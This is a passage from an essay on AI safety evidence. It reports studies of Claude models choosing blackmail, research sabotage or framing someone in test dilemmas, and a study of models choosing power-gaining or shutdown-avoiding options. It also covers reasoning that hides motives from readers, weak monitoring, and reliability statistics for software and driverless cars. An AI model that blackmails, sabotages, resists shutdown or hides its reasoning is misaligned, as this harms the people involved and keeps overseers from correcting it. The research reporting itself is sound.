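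Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was a gap in the training data. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in harmless behaviour consisted of ordinary chats, without the tools that let a model act by itself. In the dilemmas, it seems to have reverted to behaviour learned from the stories about AI in its original training text. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This supports a modest version of Branwen's worry.

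The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it took the harmful option in dilemmas involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
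| More examples with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice conversations worked as well as the largest set of direct examples and used one twenty-eighth as much text, even though the person, not the AI, faced the dilemma in them. The quality of the advice was essential. In the full method, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate of harmful choices was 19 percent.

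More importantly, the model trained on advice did best in separate automated audits of behaviour in other situations. Training on scenarios like the test reduced misbehaviour on the test without comparably improving the audit results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained in this way, almost never chose blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. So a developer who trains directly on a test may fix the measured behaviour but leave the wider problem in place and lose a way of detecting it.

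Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories of AIs behaving well. Few if any of these texts were about blackmail, yet the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. In another experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later training with rewards, though these were for harmless behaviour. The researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when rewards encourage it.

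These results show that good behaviour can extend beyond the training examples, but in ways that are hard to predict. Few people would have guessed that giving advice teaches restraint more efficiently than practising restraint. Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) was less encouraging. Lindsey, who studies the internals of neural networks at Anthropic, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because most of the methods that Kutasov and colleagues compared did much worse than the best one.

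Lindsey adds that wrong aims may become harder to detect from what a model writes. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read the reasoning it does write may learn less about why it acted.

*Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes extending training to decisions such as whether to evade human control, or how to run the world if the chance arose. This is like moving the coin in some of the training levels, except that the coin really was in those places, whereas a developer would have to invent the opportunity to run the world. The paper acknowledges that such training could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system.

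### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic's regular assessment of its models' aims, the *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that a model is very unlikely to have seriously harmful aims across its behaviour that tests have missed. It also lists limitations that closely match the context disaster argument: a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, and harmful aims that appear only in certain contexts might be harder to find than expected. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, points out that the company raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low".

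The evaluation group METR reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

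Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing. A company has little reason to let through criticism it could have blocked, so the unfavourable findings are probably not exaggerated.

Cotra (2026) explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that a more definite verdict is hard to reach because there is no settled way to measure whether a system might try to undermine human control, and because it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model's aims or just taught it to do well on tests of those aims.

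A reassurance based on limited ability also has to be reassessed for each stronger model, and it could become outdated sooner if models speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research as well. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

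## What tests could settle the question

A company that wants to show its system is safe usually starts with its record of miles, flights or answers without a serious failure. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on the length of the record and is easy to calculate.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car has met 300 electric unicycles and handled all of them correctly. If each encounter has the same probability $p$ of a failure and the encounters are independent, the chance of $n$ encounters without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually rule out any value of $p$ that would make the observed record less than 5 percent likely. The largest value left satisfies

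$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 encounters without a failure, a car's failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent. The rate may be much lower, but a car that failed in 1 percent of encounters would pass the same test about once in 20 attempts.

To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers need about three billion hours of operation without a failure. One machine running continuously would take about 340,000 years to accumulate them.

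### Why testing stops short of one in a billion

In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli made this point about flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a program that may fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers would wait more than a million years on average to see one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

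One shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to 0.08 percent as testers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after testers had removed 23 bugs, but the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. Suppose there are three versions, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in ten billion hours. But if the actual rate is once in ten million hours, a test lasting a century would probably not reveal it, and engineers who assumed independence would underestimate the rate of joint failure more than 300-fold. In an experiment with 27 versions of one program,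 joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that make few decisions in use, if each decision can be tested quickly, because testing can then go much faster than real time. At a tenth of a second per test, testing a program that makes one decision a day would take about 16 months instead of a million years. A language model that advises on rare, important decisions might qualify, since its developer can run thousands of copies. But testers also have to check whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it.

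Later writers have mostly accepted the argument. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can scientifically justify claiming "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but notes how hard it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability that way. These limits apply to conventional software as much as to learned models.

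### Counting deaths per mile

Road deaths are more common than airliner failures, so testing can show more about the safety of cars. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that, at a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, puts the 2025 rate at 1.10, which lowers the requirement to 272 million miles.

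By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly that distance. Even a record without a single death would therefore only just show that its cars match the national average. One death in a crash involving a Waymo car, whoever caused it, raises the requirement considerably:

| Deaths observed | Miles needed for 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1.10 per 100 million |
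|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million |
| 1 | 431 million |
| 2 | 572 million |
| 3 | 705 million |

The national rate is also a poor match for Waymo's driving, because it includes rural roads, freeways and motorcycles. The rate changes over time as well. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts it at 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles for the first quarter of 2026, which would require 303 million miles without a death.

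Small improvements are much harder to demonstrate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if driverless cars caused 20 percent fewer deaths than human drivers, a test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of confirming that they were safer. Waymo reported driving a little over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, 11 billion miles would take about 50 years.

Injuries are frequent enough to give an answer now. The percentages on Waymo's safety page imply that its cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Three crashes are compatible with a true average of up to 7.75, so the reduction is at least 87 percent if the human figure is accurate. Peter Bishop, a software reliability specialist, suggested in 2016 that counting crashes instead of deaths would make the test practical. Thomas (2016),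 in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that the cars must then face the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers.

### What every bound assumes

The rule of three, like the guarantees of learning theory, holds only if future miles come from the same source as the test miles. Suppose that after 272 million miles without a death, one mile in 10,000 begins to involve something new, and that the cars cause one death in every 10,000 of those miles. This adds one death per 100 million miles, which is nearly the human rate, and no one could have predicted it from the test record. Anyone who cites the mileage as proof of future safety assumes that such changes will be rare or harmless, which the critics deny.

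The software changes as well as the roads. If Waymo updated its software every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles. A month without deaths would, by itself, show only that the death rate was below about 17 per 100 million miles, some 16 times the human rate. Engineers can carry over part of the earlier record if they have reason to think an update left most behaviour unchanged. Replaying old recordings through the new software helps them check this, but only for situations the fleet has already encountered.

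In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 exchange among safety engineers, Strigini considers Kalra and Paddock's conclusion right on the assumptions that accident-free operation is the only evidence and that the system and its use do not change. Someone with other evidence, such as evidence about how the car works, may be able to conclude more from the same miles.

### Getting more from fewer tests

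Engineers can look for failures instead of waiting for them. If they know that all fatal errors occur in 0.1 percent of driving, such as encounters with pedestrians on unlit roads, they can test only there. About 272,000 such miles without a fatal error would then provide as much evidence of safety as 272 million ordinary ones. This works only if they have found all the dangerous conditions. A deliberate search can also turn up failures too contrived to occur in use, while missing common ones that nobody thought to look for.

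Testing a model on events that happened after its training ended, as the forecasting tournaments do, rules out memorisation. For a car, the equivalent would be to freeze the model and then test it on vehicles that came onto the market later. The number of new kinds of vehicle matters more than the number of encounters. A car that handles 3,000 encounters with one new unicycle has passed only one trial of coping with new vehicles. If it handles 30 new kinds without a serious mistake, the upper bound on the share of new kinds it would mishandle is still about 10 percent.

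Companies can also release a system in stages. If a fleet drives 10 million miles without a death, the rule of three puts an upper bound of three on the expected number of deaths in the next 10 million, provided conditions stay the same. Expanding gradually therefore limits the harm a hidden fault can do while the record grows. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies of this kind, and rules that regulators revise as the results come in. People on the road during the early stages bear more of the risk, while later users get more of the benefit. Strigini raises this transfer of risk as an ethical question in its own right.

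### Forecasting rare failures from a small sample

A test that records only success or failure discards information about which successes were close to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these near-failures to predict failures at a much larger scale. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a request that it nearly always refuses may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer. The researchers measure this chance for each request in a small sample, even if the model never gives a harmful answer during the test.

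They then look at how the highest chances grow with the size of the sample. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one request in $n$ exceeds. In the tail, their method assumes

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k},$$

and it estimates $C$ and $k$ from the ten riskiest requests. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of success ($10^{-6}$), and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest request in 10,000 will succeed about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60. The form of the curve comes from extreme value theory.

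To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with results from sets of 10,000 to 90,000. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one particular harmful text, which is quicker than generating many answers. The forecast for the riskiest request was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time. When they used 900 requests to forecast misuse across 90,000, the forecast was that close 86 percent of the time.

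The forecasts were too low, the dangerous kind of error, 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Jones and colleagues also forecast how likely a model was to choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown when developers gave it different instructions. The average error was 5 percentage points across all the multiple-choice questions, but 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the small sample had made the bad option the more likely choice.

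An estimate that is off by up to a factor of ten is still better than the rule of three. After 900 harmless answers, the rule's upper bound is 300 harmful ones in the next 90,000, however close the model came to failing.

The method's main limitation for an open world is that the small and large samples came from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues say that attackers may adapt and that people may use models in new ways, but they leave both problems to later work. They also extrapolated at most a thousandfold, whereas deployed models answer billions of requests a day. The method would also miss a failure that gives no sign beforehand. If a model behaves badly only when it detects that a test is over, its near-failures during the test may not reveal the problem.

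### Observations that would decide each premise

No amount of mileage can settle whether the future will resemble the past, so the more useful tests measure what happened when conditions changed. The following results would favour one side or the other.

| Premise | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New situations keep arising | In a fixed operating domain, cars keep meeting new kinds of situation that need a new response | Such situations become steadily rarer until almost none appear |
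| 2. Models are reliable only in familiar situations | Failures jump in new cities and with objects invented after training | Failure rates start close to the old ones |
| 3. Data and scale do not reduce failures enough | Failures in unfamiliar conditions fall much more slowly than ordinary failures | Both fall at similar rates, and serious failures reach a tolerable level |
| 4. Models cannot be relied on to notice | Most serious errors come without a warning | Warnings precede nearly all serious errors, with few false alarms |
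| 5. The rest of the system cannot compensate | Safeguards fail together in unfamiliar situations | Safeguards stop nearly all the model's errors, even as fleets grow |

Driving in new cities is one test, and some evidence already exists. Waymo reported 86 percent fewer injury crashes in its first 5.4 million driverless miles in Atlanta than human drivers would have had, close to its overall result. By June 2026, its Atlanta rate was 0.81 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.56 in Phoenix, where it has driven longest. The Atlanta rate is based on only about seven crashes, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.7.

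This counts against a strict version of the second premise, but it has two weaknesses as evidence about learned models. Waymo maps and tests a city before it carries passengers there, so its first published miles are not its first on those streets. Five cities are also a small sample of possible changes. Even if all five had gone well, the upper bound on the share of new cities that would go badly would be 45 percent. Stronger evidence would come from a company that published its failure rate from the first day of testing in each city, before retraining the model on local data.

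Developers could compare rates of improvement by testing each new model on the same sets of familiar and unfamiliar cases. Suppose four generations of models cut errors on familiar cases from 2 to 0.2 percent. If errors on unfamiliar cases drop from 20 to 2 percent, opponents of the third premise have good reason to expect further progress. If they drop only to 15 percent, the average score has hidden how little the models improved on unfamiliar cases. Developers would have to keep the unfamiliar cases out of training and replace them regularly, because a case becomes familiar once a model has been trained on it.

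The National Academies propose a related kind of benchmark that would divide a task into scenarios, rate how much harm each could cause, and require a model to keep the risk below a set level however common each scenario becomes. Good performance on empty roads could then not offset failures with fallen motorcyclists.

Cars make it unusually easy to test whether a model can signal when its predictions may be wrong. The National Academies point out that a car that predicts where a cyclist will go can observe the true path within seconds. The car could therefore predict a region that should contain the cyclist's position 99 percent of the time, then count how often it did. If the figure is 99 percent for bicycles and 98 percent for vehicles invented after training, the model's uncertainty estimates are still accurate for unfamiliar vehicles. If it is 60 percent for the new vehicles, the model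 is overconfident in the cases where caution matters. For the test to be fair, the company should fix the warning threshold in advance and publish the false alarms.

A company could test its safeguards by replaying the model's recorded errors in simulation with one safeguard switched off at a time. Comparing the share of errors each safeguard catches in unfamiliar and ordinary situations would show whether the safeguards share a weakness. The number of requests for remote help per mile would show how much a low crash rate depends on people.

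Engineers can use the Good-Turing estimate to track how quickly new kinds of situations appear, but they would first have to agree on which differences make a situation new. The National Academies consider it an open question whether anyone can estimate how many kinds of objects a training set lacks, or set a limit on how much the conditions a system meets will differ from its training data.

Few organisations do this sort of testing. The National Academies distinguish performance under expected conditions, slightly changed conditions, and conditions nobody predicted. They find that machine-learning researchers have concentrated on expected conditions and largely ignored unpredicted ones. Almost no methods exist for evaluating a whole system during operation.

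### Which standard applies

The results above would still leave people disagreeing about how safe is safe enough. The Wright brothers, for example, accepted risks that no airline passenger would. According to the National Academies, too little tolerance for risk can hold back useful inventions, while too much leads to deaths.

The natural comparison for a driverless taxi is the human driver it replaces. If regulators wait for certainty while the cars are already safer, people will die in crashes that the cars would have avoided. But human drivers set a low standard. Streetsblog USA (2026), a news site that campaigns for safer streets, called it much too low in a headline about Waymo's results. The standard also rises over time. The US traffic death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, so a car that only matched the drivers of that year would look dangerous now.

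The aviation standard is far stricter. At an average of 25 miles an hour, the speed Kalra and Paddock assume, 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 deaths per billion hours. FAA guidance allows any one type of catastrophic failure about once in a billion hours. A company would have to drive 75 billion miles without a failure to demonstrate that level, which would take about 360 years at Waymo's reported pace.

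The National Academies cite a 2022 airline fatality risk so low that a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Engineers establish such figures with a safety case, a structured argument from the design, the analysis of possible faults and the test results, rather than by test flights alone. Critics therefore ask too much if they demand that learned systems prove a failure rate of one in a billion by testing, since conventional software could not do it either. But a safety case works only if the system operates in conditions similar to those its designers considered, so an open world weakens this kind of evidence too.

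Ruling out a catastrophe that people could not recover from requires something closer to certainty, and a clean record helps least there. If each year counts as one trial, ten years without a catastrophe show only that the annual risk is below 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Nobody can let a catastrophe happen to improve the estimate. Developers can count lesser failures and near misses, but these are informative only if a catastrophe would have similar causes. The rest of the argument has to come from knowing what the system cannot do. METR's reviewers also relied mainly on this when they judged the present risk to be low.
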